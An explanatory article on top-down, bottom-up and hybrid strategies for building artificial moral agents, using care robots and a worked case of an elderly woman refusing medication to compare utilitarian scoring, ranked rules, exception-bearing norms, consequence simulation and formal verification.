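# Top-down and bottom-up strategies for building artificial moral agents, and how well they suit care robots

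## What are the two strategies, and why would a care robot need either?

An artificial moral agent is a robot or computer program that takes moral considerations into account in choosing its actions, whether or not it is conscious or can be held responsible for them. Researchers in machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, usually sort the ways of building one into two strategies. In the top-down approach, designers turn an explicit moral theory or set of principles into an algorithm, which the machine applies to the cases it meets. In the bottom-up approach, designers give the machine no principles to start with, and train or evolve it until its behaviour resembles that of a morally praiseworthy person.

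Care robots assist, monitor or keep company with people who need care, at home or in an institution. They are a hard test for both strategies because much of their work consists of small decisions about somebody else's health, privacy and freedom.

### What counts as an artificial moral agent

The definition is deliberately undemanding. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) postpone the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and ask only how to get one to act as if it were a moral agent. Colin Allen is a philosopher of science and mind, Wendell Wallach was then a lecturer at Yale's bioethics centre, and Iva Smit was a consultant on AI-based decision systems. They disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but thought the engineering could go ahead either way.

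Their case for building artificial moral agents rests on protecting people rather than assigning blame. A toaster that catches fire is not guilty of anything, and the same may be true of a robot that does harm without registering it, but someone still gets hurt. To avoid causing harm, a machine needs some way to detect that an action could be harmful. Designers cannot always identify these actions in advance, since hundreds of engineers may contribute to one system and no single person may understand how the finished system will respond to a new situation.

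It is also hard to define "good" for an artificial moral agent. A good chess program wins games and a good robot vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision, but nobody has written a comparable specification for moral behaviour. Allen and colleagues ask whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays its owner's errands, and whether the owner should be able to change how the robot is set to respond.

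Some critics worry that calling a machine an "agent" helps people shed responsibility for their own technology. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview, took this worry seriously, and it contributes to a larger dispute over whether such machines should exist. But he hoped the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" would serve as a warning instead. Artificial sweeteners are not sugar, and hearing the word "artificial" might similarly keep users from overestimating the machine.

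Wallach and Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines* places machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how far a machine acts without a person directing it. Ethical sensitivity is how far it can detect and respond to the morally relevant features of a situation. A hammer has neither. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on an ethical problem but leaves the action to them has the reverse. Increasing one does not increase the other, so robots can become more autonomous without becoming more ethically sensitive.

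Wallach and Allen use these two dimensions to distinguish operational from functional morality. A machine has operational morality when its designers have decided in advance what behaviour is acceptable. For example, the child-safety lock on a medicine cabinet reflects a concern for children, but people did all the moral thinking before the lock left the factory. This approach works when the machine's surroundings are fairly closed and it has few options.

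A machine has functional morality if it can, to some degree, assess a moral problem and choose accordingly. Suppose an old man turns down a glass of water. A robot with functional morality might check how much he has drunk that day, how hot the room is and whether he has asked to be left alone, then decide whether to offer again. Yale Scientific, Yale's undergraduate science magazine, explains the difference by what designers can foresee. While a robot's autonomy and sensitivity are limited, they can directly program the right behaviour for each expected situation, but beyond that point they can't. Allen said he and Wallach did not intend a hard boundary, and that they chose the word "functional" to acknowledge that such capacities may fall short of full human moral agency.

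### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) gives the definitions that later writers repeat. Top-down approaches involve "turning explicit theories of moral behaviour into algorithms". Bottom-up approaches attempt to "train or evolve agents whose behaviour emulates morally praiseworthy human behaviour".

The word "explicit" in the first definition means that somebody has written the moral content down before the machine runs, so other people can read it and object to it. Bottom-up design also requires moral judgment, as the word "praiseworthy" in the second definition implies, because someone has to decide whose behaviour deserves imitation or which actions earn a reward. However, bottom-up designers don't have to state the rule behind that judgment.

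*From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, an article in the journal *AI & Society*, mentions several theories that designers could use in the top-down approach: the golden rule, utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall) and the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The chosen theory defines the control architecture by which the system evaluates a possible action. In the bottom-up approach, according to the same article, designers create an environment in which the agent tries out courses of action and earns rewards for the praiseworthy ones, and the system has to discover the goal, if there is one.

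"Train or evolve" covers two different procedures. Training adjusts a single system in light of its experience. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) report in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* that Allen, Smit and Wallach compared this to the way a child learns. Evolving involves varying many programs, scoring each against some criterion of fitness and breeding the next generation from the best. Wallach (2007) traced the bottom-up idea to the theory of evolution, developmental psychology, theories of learning and the engineer's habit of adjusting a system until it does what it should. He thought it might be possible to evolve moral propensities in artificial life forms, since some human ones seem to be inborn, but said that evolving any complex agent inside a computer is difficult.

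Allen described the trade-off in his interview. Rules make the ethical commitments explicit, and people can use them to explain a decision afterwards, but it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in every situation. A learning system can respond to new situations with limited information, but once it becomes complex enough, people often cannot tell why it did what it did.

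The idea of giving rules to robots is much older than the distinction between top-down and bottom-up strategies. Asimov formulated his laws in the 1940s: a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Many of his stories are about the ways these laws fail. An encyclopedia article, *Artificial Morality*, traces the philosophical background to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. It also cites two works from 1965, the cyberneticist Warren McCulloch's sketch of levels of motivation in games and Michael Frayn's comic novel *The Tin Men*, in which researchers test robots for altruism by putting them in life rafts. By the 1990s the philosopher Peter Danielson was running computer simulations to see how social values might emerge among artificial creatures.

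The distinction between the two strategies grew out of an article that an artificial-intelligence journal invited Allen to write. He chose the question of how to make a machine behave ethically from a leading AI figure's list of topics where philosophers could help. Allen was not an ethicist, so he recruited a colleague who was, Gary Varner. They began by asking whether anyone could compute a theory such as Immanuel Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's. Their paper, written with Jason Zinser, came out in 2000, and *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* credits it with coining the phrase "artificial moral agents".

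Allen later recalled that this line of questioning became the "top down" approach in his book with Wallach. The label had already appeared in the subtitle of the 2005 paper. Engineers would have found the terms familiar, since they commonly analyse a task from the top down and then assemble the components from the bottom up.

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen, argues in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019) that each strategy joins a view of ethics to a style of software design. Top-down designers treat morality as the application of principles to particular cases, and they write software that derives what to do from rules. The bottom-up approach is close to moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not consist in applying general principles to cases. Particularists often compare moral skill to perception, or to the practical wisdom that Aristotle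 thought people acquire through upbringing. The bottom-up approach pairs this view with software that finds patterns in data, such as an artificial neural network.

A disagreement about how to design the software can therefore be a disagreement about what morality is. If particularists are right, even a longer and better list of rules will be incomplete. But if they are wrong, a machine that only imitates good behaviour may lack the reasons that made the behaviour good.

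The pairing is loose, however. A utilitarian could train a neural network by rewarding it for total wellbeing. Some programs learn an explicit principle from examples, and researchers classify these programs in different ways.

A hybrid approach gives the machine a fixed framework of values or principles and lets it learn how to apply them or how much weight to give each one. In the version Misselhorn proposes for elder care, the framework contains the values that matter in care, and the robot learns how its user ranks them.

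### What care robots do today

Care robots differ a good deal in their potential to cause moral problems. In their 2021 survey, Pirni and colleagues list My Spoon, which feeds people who cannot feed themselves, and RIBA, which moves patients from one place to another. Other machines carry objects around a room or monitor a person's health. Nursebots remind old people to eat, drink, take their medicine and brush their teeth, and small humanoids such as Pepper and NAO answer questions and play simple games.

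Many of the machines in homes in 2026 combine reminders, monitoring and conversation. Hyodol is a soft doll with pigtails, made by a South Korean company of the same name, which says about 14,500 are in use. Local authorities supply many of them to old people who live alone. *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (AFP, via Geo News, 2026) describes one in the flat of 78-year-old Bang Chun-ja. It greets her when she comes home, sings when she is bored and reminds her about meals and medication. It can converse using ChatGPT and also has scripts that the head of the company, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with old people. With the user's prior consent, the company shares certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with the user's welfare worker. In the United States, a lamp-like tabletop device called ElliQ offers similar companionship and safety monitoring.

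Stretch 4, made by the American company Hello Robot, can also move about. A University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting one in the home of Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, who could not find enough home care. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, the wheeled robot leaves its charging station several times a day. It asks Brian, who has a brain injury and dementia, whether he wants to exercise, waits for a yes or no, and plays a workout video if he says yes. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water, and gives medication reminders. According to the same story, humanoid robots are far from useful in most homes, and are dangerous to a person with limited mobility if the robots trip and fall.

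People want more from care robots than most of them can do. Old people want them to prevent falls and caregivers want help moving people, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) announces a Texas programme that is evaluating tools for social isolation, medication management and mobility.

Much of the morality in the current machines is operational. People decided beforehand that a Hyodol would send health recordings only with consent. Kim also decided that the doll should seem to depend on its owner, because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them. One of its greetings for a returning owner therefore ends "Next time you go out, please take me with you!" Whether one finds this touching or manipulative, Kim chose it, and the doll does not weigh whether a particular owner would be better off going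 out alone.

Fixed choices of this kind work poorly even in ordinary situations, and reminders are the clearest example. A person can easily miss a single prompt about lunch, but a prompt every five minutes is nagging, which is worse from a device that follows them from room to room. How insistent the robot should be depends on the person and on what is at stake.

Reporting raises a similar difficulty. If someone has not moved for a while, she may have fallen, or she may be asleep in her chair. A robot that calls her daughter after ten minutes will raise many false alarms, and one that waits three hours may leave her on the floor. Misselhorn describes such a case as a conflict between health and autonomy, and points out that people will want different things from the robot. People who are afraid that something could happen to them may welcome the interruption, while those who highly value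 their independence may find it infuriating.

Another conflict is over how much the robot should watch the person. Constant monitoring, with reports to a hospital or care facility, would catch more problems early. Someone who worries more about her health than her privacy might choose it, while her neighbour might not. The three conflicts also affect one another, since a robot that watches less has less information when it must decide whether to remind or report.

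### The declined tablet

In one example, an 82-year-old woman lives alone with a care robot. She is mentally competent, so she can understand information about her treatment, weigh it and decide. When the robot tells her it is time to take a prescribed tablet, she says no. The robot can remind her again later, accept her refusal, or notify a nurse.

A second reminder is a small intrusion, and she may have been busy with the kettle the first time. By the fifth, the reminders have become pressure, and she cannot easily get away from a machine in her home. Accepting the refusal respects that she is an adult who runs her own life, but then nobody finds out if she has confused this tablet with another one. Telling the nurse brings in someone with the training and standing to talk it over, but it also passes on something she may regard as her own business. If she learns that every "no" reaches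 the surgery, she may start saying "yes" and leaving the tablet in a drawer.

The answer could depend on how dangerous a missed dose is. If the tablet is a statin, which lowers cholesterol over years, skipping it for a day hardly matters. If it is a short-acting anticoagulant that protects her from a stroke, her protection can lapse within a day. The answer could also depend on whether this is her first refusal or her fifth in a row.

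Another question is whether she understands the risk. Even a competent woman may refuse the white tablet believing it is a vitamin, because nobody explained the new prescription. The robot could tell her what the tablet is for, which would be a more useful reminder than repeating the time.

The last is what she has said before, which can count for or against accepting her refusal. Perhaps she told the nurse a month ago that her water tablet keeps her running to the toilet and that she means to skip it whenever her daughter takes her out. The nurse agreed, and her daughter is taking her out today. Or perhaps she asked the robot in the spring not to take no for an answer, because she knows that she puts things off. In that case, her refusal this morning conflicts with her own earlier instruction. She may also have said whether the robot should tell the nurse about missed doses.

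If each of the three facts were either true or false, there would be eight combinations. A designer and a nurse could list the right action for each in a table, and a robot that looked up its answer there would need only operational morality. The hard part is knowing which row applies, because danger comes in degrees and the robot has to infer whether she understands the risk from a remark like "Oh, not that one today".

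A designer working top-down therefore has to state how much risk outweighs a competent refusal, in terms the robot can apply to such a remark. A designer working bottom-up needs many examples of such refusals, along with the responses of carers whom someone has judged to be good. From these, the robot can learn to tell whether a woman has made a decision or has confused her boxes.

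## How is a moral theory turned into a program?

Top-down programs work in much the same way whatever moral theory their designers choose. The designers decide how to represent a situation to the machine, perhaps as facts that are true or false, or as a number for each person affected. When the machine has to make a decision, it lists the available actions. It then scores each action, or rules out those the theory forbids, and carries out the best of those that remain. Afterwards it can report which score or rule determined its choice.

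In the case of the declined tablet, the three possible actions are easy to list, but representing the situation requires inferring the woman's state of mind. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of distress, which a machine might estimate from a person's heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. All the later steps rely on such estimates, so a robot that misreads her can apply a good theory correctly and still do the wrong thing.

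Designers have many ethical theories to choose from. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. It sorts ethical theories into consequentialism, which judges an action by its results; deontology, which judges it by duties or rules; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Virtue ethics gives a top-down programmer the least to work with, because it describes good people rather than which action to take in a dilemma.

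### Adding up pleasure

Jeremy, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism, is perhaps the most literal translation of a moral theory into code. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain how it works in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. In Bentham's theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everybody affected equally. The team began their attempt to make ethics computable with this theory because Bentham thought of it as arithmetic.

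The user of Jeremy types in a possible action and the name of someone it affects. The user then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the pleasure into 2, 1, 0, -1 or -2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. After the user has done this for every person and every action, the program calculates

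total for an action = sum, over everyone affected, of pleasure × likelihood

and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, the theory counts both as right.

Suppose a care robot used this method when the woman declines her tablet, and only she and her daughter are affected. In this invented example, insisting would very probably annoy the woman somewhat, with a moderate chance of greatly relieving her daughter. Leaving the woman alone would very probably please her somewhat, with a small chance of greatly upsetting her daughter.

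| Action | Woman | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist | -1 × 0.8 = -0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Leave her alone | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | -2 × 0.2 = -0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave her alone, if the daughter's distress is likelier | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | -2 × 0.5 = -1.0 | -0.2 |

On the first set of estimates, the total is 0.4 for leaving her alone and 0.2 for insisting, so the robot should leave her alone. If the likelihood of the daughter's distress goes up one step, from 0.2 to 0.5, the total for leaving her alone falls to -0.2 and the robot should insist. The switch comes at a likelihood of 0.3, which Jeremy's scale does not include. Since the theory is the same in both cases, whoever enters the daughter's distress as "not very likely" or "somewhat likely" has made the decision, perhaps without realising it.

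The method also has trouble accounting for whose decision it is to take the tablet. Suppose the woman also has a son, who would feel just as his sister does in the first version. The total for insisting rises to 1.2 and the total for leaving her alone falls to 0. Her reasons and the danger of a missed dose haven't changed, but insisting now scores higher than respecting her refusal because she has one more worried relative.

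This is a mild form of the problem that leads most ethicists to reject Bentham's theory. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can permit people to violate one person's rights whenever that is likely to produce the best total. They give the example of killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

They still see advantages in using a machine. A program can do the arithmetic strictly where a person would guess, be impartial, and consider every available action. They conclude that machines could follow the theory at least as well as people can, given the same data. Jeremy easily meets that condition because a person supplies the data, but a robot alone with the woman would have to produce the estimates itself. The team later moved to a theory with several duties that can outweigh one another, and to a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts how to settle conflicts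 between those duties.

### Duties as filters

Designers who want to keep a person's refusal from being outweighed can write duties and prohibitions directly into the program. In the simplest design, each prohibition is a logical condition, and the program rules out any action that meets it. This may rule out every available action. If the robot must not pressure the woman, let her come to harm or pass on private information, and her refusal is dangerous, then pressing her to change her mind, accepting her refusal and telling someone else all break a rule.

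Ranking the principles avoids this deadlock. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes one design in which programmers give the machine an "ethical policy", a list of principles in order of seriousness. Another part of the system labels each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the machine picks the least unethical action. If the policy for the tablet puts harm first, pressure second and disclosure third, the robot notifies the nurse. If pressure and disclosure swap places, it reminds her again to take the tablet. If the tablet is a statin, nobody would label one missed dose as harm, so accepting the refusal violates no principle and the robot accepts it.

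A fixed order of principles is crude, because people usually think that a principle gives way in some circumstances and not in others. Several research groups therefore write rules with built-in exceptions, called SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Getir Yaman and colleagues worked with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists to develop a language for these rules. Each rule names an event and a required response, and can add exceptions that begin with "unless".

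*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule for a healthcare robot. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. Even then, it should open them if the user is highly distressed.

The word "unless" turns out to be awkward to put into logic. The philosopher W. V. Quine treated "A unless B" as meaning "A or B", but with two or more exceptions that reading leads to inconsistencies. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use a chain of conditions instead, only one of which can be true at a time. For the curtains, the chain would be:

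- asked, and not undressed: open them
- asked, undressed, and not highly distressed: leave them closed and explain
- asked, undressed, and highly distressed: open them

Even this leaves room for disagreement. Suppose the robot has this rule for the tablet: when she declines, remind her again in half an hour, unless she has already declined twice, in which case accept her refusal, unless a missed dose is dangerous, in which case notify the nurse. If she declines her anticoagulant for the first time, the robot reminds her under De Sanctis and colleagues' scheme, because the second exception applies only if the first one does too. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the outermost exception that holds, here the one about a dangerous missed dose, so the robot notifies the nurse. A carer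 might not notice that the English sentence has two meanings.

The rules also need numbers. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people dress and rewrote them in a formal language as 117 distinct requirements. Some of the originals contained words such as "timely" and "high accuracy", which a specialist who had run laboratory dressing experiments helped to turn into figures. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five ticks of the system's clock in another, and "high accuracy" in detecting a possible collision became a probability of at least 0.9.

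The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the specialist. Those figures concern safety more than morality, but a rule for the tablet would need to be just as specific. A robot can't follow the instruction "Remind her again later" until somebody chooses a number of minutes. General moral principles are harder to program because they leave far more than a number unspecified.

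### A robot that predicts harm

A robot can follow a rule against letting people come to harm only if it can predict harm. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. Every half second, it could simulate the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions and estimate the danger to the robot and anyone nearby.

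In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The outcomes for each are scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stops or turns left, it scores 0, but the person falls in and scores 10. If it drives straight ahead, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them and keeps the person out of the hole.

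Under the ethical rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, which in this example is the collision.

In the experiment, the hole was a marked-off area of the floor, and a second robot that could not detect it stood in for the person. The ethical robot intercepted the second robot and turned it away from the hole in every run. The team then added another stand-in, so that two were heading for the hole at once. Over 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

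Winfield (2014) explains, in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the 14 failures happened because the robot "dithers", not because it lacked time. It starts towards one companion, detects the danger to the other, changes course and reaches neither. He and his colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the companions because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

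However, almost any rule would have helped, including tossing a coin and sticking to the result. A program that recalculates twice a second needs a rule that makes it finish what it has started, and few moral theories include one because people rarely need to be told this. A care robot with nearly equal totals for two options could switch between them in the same way, starting a reminder and stopping halfway through.

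The consequence engine is a filter that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and, in the words of an article on Robohub, a robotics website, "tells it what not to do". Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* classes the machine as consequentialist because the filter depends on outcomes. It argues that consequentialism suits engineers because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue.

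That advantage shrinks in a home. The simulator had to predict a fall into a hole a few seconds ahead, in an arena whose layout the team had programmed in beforehand, whereas the effects of a missed statin take years to appear. A robot would also struggle to predict whether the woman will hide her tablets once she learns that it reports her.

### Giving reasons and checking the program

Allen saw explicit rules as an advantage because people can use them to explain a decision, and both kinds of program allow this. Jeremy could show its calculations. A robot with written rules can report which rule and exception it applied, so someone who objects knows what to dispute.

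De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. They mark each clause with the principles it serves and the ones it sacrifices. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why she can't eat yet, and they mark this clause as sacrificing her dignity and autonomy. If her glucose is low, the robot gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. The marks make the trade-offs explicit, though a patient could still think the rule too strict.

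Written rules also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a description of a system satisfies a stated requirement. A common method is model checking, in which software checks every possible run of a model of the system, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone thought to try. Dennis and Fisher (2024) say in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that top-down systems are generally easier to verify than bottom-up ones, because computer scientists have long verified programs that reason with explicit symbols.

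In one study, software ranked a robot's possible tasks by Asimov's laws. The researchers gave it every combination of rankings for two or three tasks and proved that whenever it chose a task that endangered the robot, every alternative would have broken one of the laws about protecting and obeying people. A care organisation might want a similar proof that its robot never tells a nurse that someone has refused medication unless missing the dose would be dangerous or the person has agreed to such reports.

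Calinescu and colleagues applied several such checks to rules for ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. The full set of its rules is in the University of Toronto's *Real-world Use Cases Normative Requirements Repository*. It includes commands to remind the user, to remind her later and to inform a caregiver, which resemble the choices about the tablet.

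One rule required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the user on the floor. If she did not agree, the robot could not call for four minutes. Another rule required a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. An automatic check found that these rules conflict, though each sounds reasonable on its own. If the alarm goes off a minute after she falls and refuses help, the robot must call within the next two minutes but is forbidden to call for the next three. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict.

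A second check revealed a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the rule that was meant to respect her wishes would have stopped the robot from calling for help when she most needed it. The repaired rule applies the ban only if she is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking whether she is all right and detecting whether she answers.

The last check compared the original rule about falls with a possible design in which the robot gave priority to finishing its current task. The software produced a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help five minutes later. The engineers would therefore know before anyone fell that they had to change the design.

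De Sanctis and colleagues also tested their rules in operation by putting them in a separate layer of software that monitors the robot and can override its plans. Across 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, this layer always selected the response the rules required, after an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The team also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot called ARI.

However, the 750 cases used simulated conditions, so they did not test whether a robot can tell a patient in pain from one who is merely tired. The expected answers also came from the rules themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its rules reliably and quickly, but not that a good nurse would endorse them. The four reviewers of the rules were computing researchers who had published on this kind of rule, and none took part as a patient or a nurse.

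Dennis and Fisher separate the task of proving that a program applies its ethical theory correctly from that of checking, in particular scenarios, that the theory gives the right results. They use a smart home that they programmed to follow the principle of double effect to show why both tasks are necessary. Under this principle from Catholic theology, one condition is that a bad effect must not be the means to a good one.

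In their example, a fire breaks out in the dark. The house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but they can get out only if they can see. The researchers gave the lights being on a value of -1, because lights use electricity, and people being safe a value of 10, so the total is strongly positive. But the program ruled out the evacuation because the lights, which it counted as a bad effect, are the means by which people escape.

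The program applied the principle exactly as written. Each line also looks sensible enough that the people who commissioned the system might well have approved it. When Dennis and Fisher's group first worked on the example, they could not agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would let the house turn on the lights and evacuate its occupants.

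## Why do general principles give too little guidance in care?

The programmers of the smart home that Dennis and Fisher describe at least had a precise principle to work with. Designers of care robots usually start with vaguer ones, such as "do no harm" or "respect autonomy". Few people object to them, but people who accept them can still disagree about what a robot should do when a woman pushes her tablet away.

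Pirni and colleagues' objections to building a care robot on generic principles cover five separate problems. People can interpret a principle in several ways, and two principles can conflict. A designer may not know how to measure what the robot should promote, or which moral theory is right. Any list of principles will also leave some situations out. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

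### What counts as harm

Pirni and colleagues, using an example from Wallach and Allen, ask whether a robot tasked with preventing harm to a patient would stop a surgeon from operating on her. A cut is an injury, so a robot that applied its principle literally would have to intervene. To leave the surgeon alone, it would need a concept of harm that accounts for the cut's purpose, whether the patient agreed to it and how she is likely to be in a month.

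Adding "except for medical treatment" would allow the surgeon to operate, but it would also allow a carer to sedate a patient to get a quiet night. Pirni and colleagues mention more drastic misreadings. For example, a robot told to protect people might stop them from doing anything at all, since people who do less have fewer chances of getting hurt.

A care robot is more likely to misread its principle in small ways. When the 82-year-old woman declines her tablet, the missed dose might count as harm, but so might the dizziness the tablet causes or the robot's nagging. If all three count, the robot causes harm whatever it does. If only serious injury counts, the principle gives no guidance on most of what happens in her home.

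### When two principles apply

Two principles can require opposite things even when people agree on what each one means. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks it to stop monitoring while her health risk is high. Another forbids it to notify anyone if she asks for privacy and does not consent to the alert. The rules conflict when a patient at high risk makes both requests and does not consent.

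Longer lists of principles make such conflicts more likely. Three principles form three pairs that could conflict, and ten form 45. Designers can add a higher principle that ranks the others, but Pirni and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because any criterion for overriding a rule will probably create new dilemmas.

Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethical constraints such as safety, which are not negotiable, from "soft" values such as autonomy and privacy, which people may trade off. In the case of the declined tablet, this distinction would require the robot to override the woman's refusal whenever it endangered her, regardless of the other details of the case. Medical ethics generally gives autonomy priority over safety. In England, for example, a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it.

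### Whose wellbeing, and over how long

A designer could avoid conflicts between principles by adopting only one, such as the utilitarian principle of producing the most wellbeing. The robot would then need a way to measure wellbeing. Pirni and colleagues ask whether this measure should count years of life or include psychological, economic and social wellbeing, and note that some people would rather maximise pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and similarly concluded that programmers need a definition of welfare to know what a principle is meant to achieve.

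The period over which the robot judges matters as much as the definition. One missed statin hardly matters and isn't worth an argument, so a robot that judges each morning separately could accept every refusal, and after a year the woman would have taken no statins at all. A robot that judges the year as a whole has a reason to press her.

Another question is whose wellbeing counts. Pirni and colleagues imagine a patient at home, expecting guests, when a kitchen fire spreads to other rooms, and they ask whom the robot should save. Suppose the guests have arrived, and the robot has time to lead out either the patient or two guests. If everyone counts equally, it should save the guests, but if the patient counts more than twice as much as anyone else, it should save her.

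The designer can't work out what *w* should be from the facts of the fire. Pirni and colleagues think that morally the robot should consider everybody, not only its owner. They note that people might be slow to adopt a robot that would leave them behind for their visitors. They favour taking both interests into account, but acknowledge that there is no single way to balance them.

### Which theory is right

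Suppose a dying patient asks her care robot whether she is going to recover. A utilitarian might allow a comforting lie if the truth would only make her last weeks worse. Kant held that lying is wrong even when it would help someone. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on what a lie is and how she would feel, and still disagree about what the robot should tell her.

Neither philosophers nor the public agree on moral principles, and people's intuitions do not clearly favour one theory. Misselhorn calls this disagreement "reasonable pluralism", a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. Programmers also have many theories to choose from. Woodgate and Ajmeri found twelve main principles in the computing literature, along with a good deal of research that mentions "deontology" or "consequentialism" without specifying which version.

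Pirni and colleagues suggest that deriving verdicts from first principles can make disagreements worse. Two carers who disagree about when to remind a woman to take her tablet may be able to settle on after lunch. If each must first state a general theory and deduce the answer from it, their small disagreement about timing becomes one about the foundations of ethics, which they are much less likely to settle.

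### Facts that turn out to matter

Even if a design team agreed on a theory, a measure, a ranking and the meaning of every word, its rules could still miss cases. For example, the woman's sister might come to stay without her own tablets, and the woman might offer her own dose for the day. The robot has rules for a patient who takes her tablet and for one who declines it, but not for one who gives it away. If the team adds a rule about sisters, it will still have none about grandchildren.

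The frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, underlies such gaps. It began as a technical difficulty for programs that reason in logic. A program might contain the rule that if the robot moves the tablet box, the box will be by the bed. In classical logic, it does not follow from this rule that the tablets are still in the box or that the front door is still locked. Programmers need a way to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged.

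Misselhorn reports that researchers regard this technical problem as largely solved, but that a wider, philosophical version is not close to being solved. Any new information could affect any of an agent's other beliefs, so it is hard to say in advance which facts matter to a decision. The weather usually doesn't affect whether the woman should take her tablet, but it matters a great deal if the tablet is a water tablet, the day is very hot and she has barely drunk anything, because she could become dehydrated. A robot could store all three facts without connecting them.

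The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons (2009) use the frame problem to argue that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality. Such a principle would have to allow for every fact that could change the verdict, and nobody can list those facts. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) approvingly quotes a related point by the philosopher John Horty. He observes that nobody has ever produced a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in, and doubts that people could learn or reason with one.

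Misselhorn replies that a robot does not need principles that capture all of morality. Horgan and Timmons accept that principles can capture part of it, and a part may be enough for a machine with a limited job. This is a good answer to the claim that top-down design is impossible, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a robot with partial principles also has to recognise when a situation falls outside them. A nurse following a protocol can notice that something is odd and stop, but a robot that has not connected the heat with the water tablet has no reason to do so.

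### A standard and a procedure

Defenders of top-down design can accept much of this criticism. One reply is that a standard of right action is different from a procedure for choosing actions. Utilitarianism provides a standard, but that does not mean anyone should make decisions by calculating wellbeing. Many utilitarians think people do better by following rules of thumb and forming good habits, because the calculations are too long and too easy to get wrong.

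Designers can treat a robot the same way. They could decide how often it should remind people to take their statins by comparing one reminder a day with one every ten minutes and asking which leaves people better off over a year. They would then install the better schedule, so the robot would never have to estimate anybody's wellbeing. By contrast, Jeremy, the program that adds up pleasures, applies the standard directly to make its decisions.

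Giving the robot a simple procedure leaves the problem of measurement to people who have time to debate it. But the procedure will sometimes depart from the theory. People who know the theory can still predict what the robot will do if the procedure gives the right answer in nearly every case, but not if it is right only half the time.

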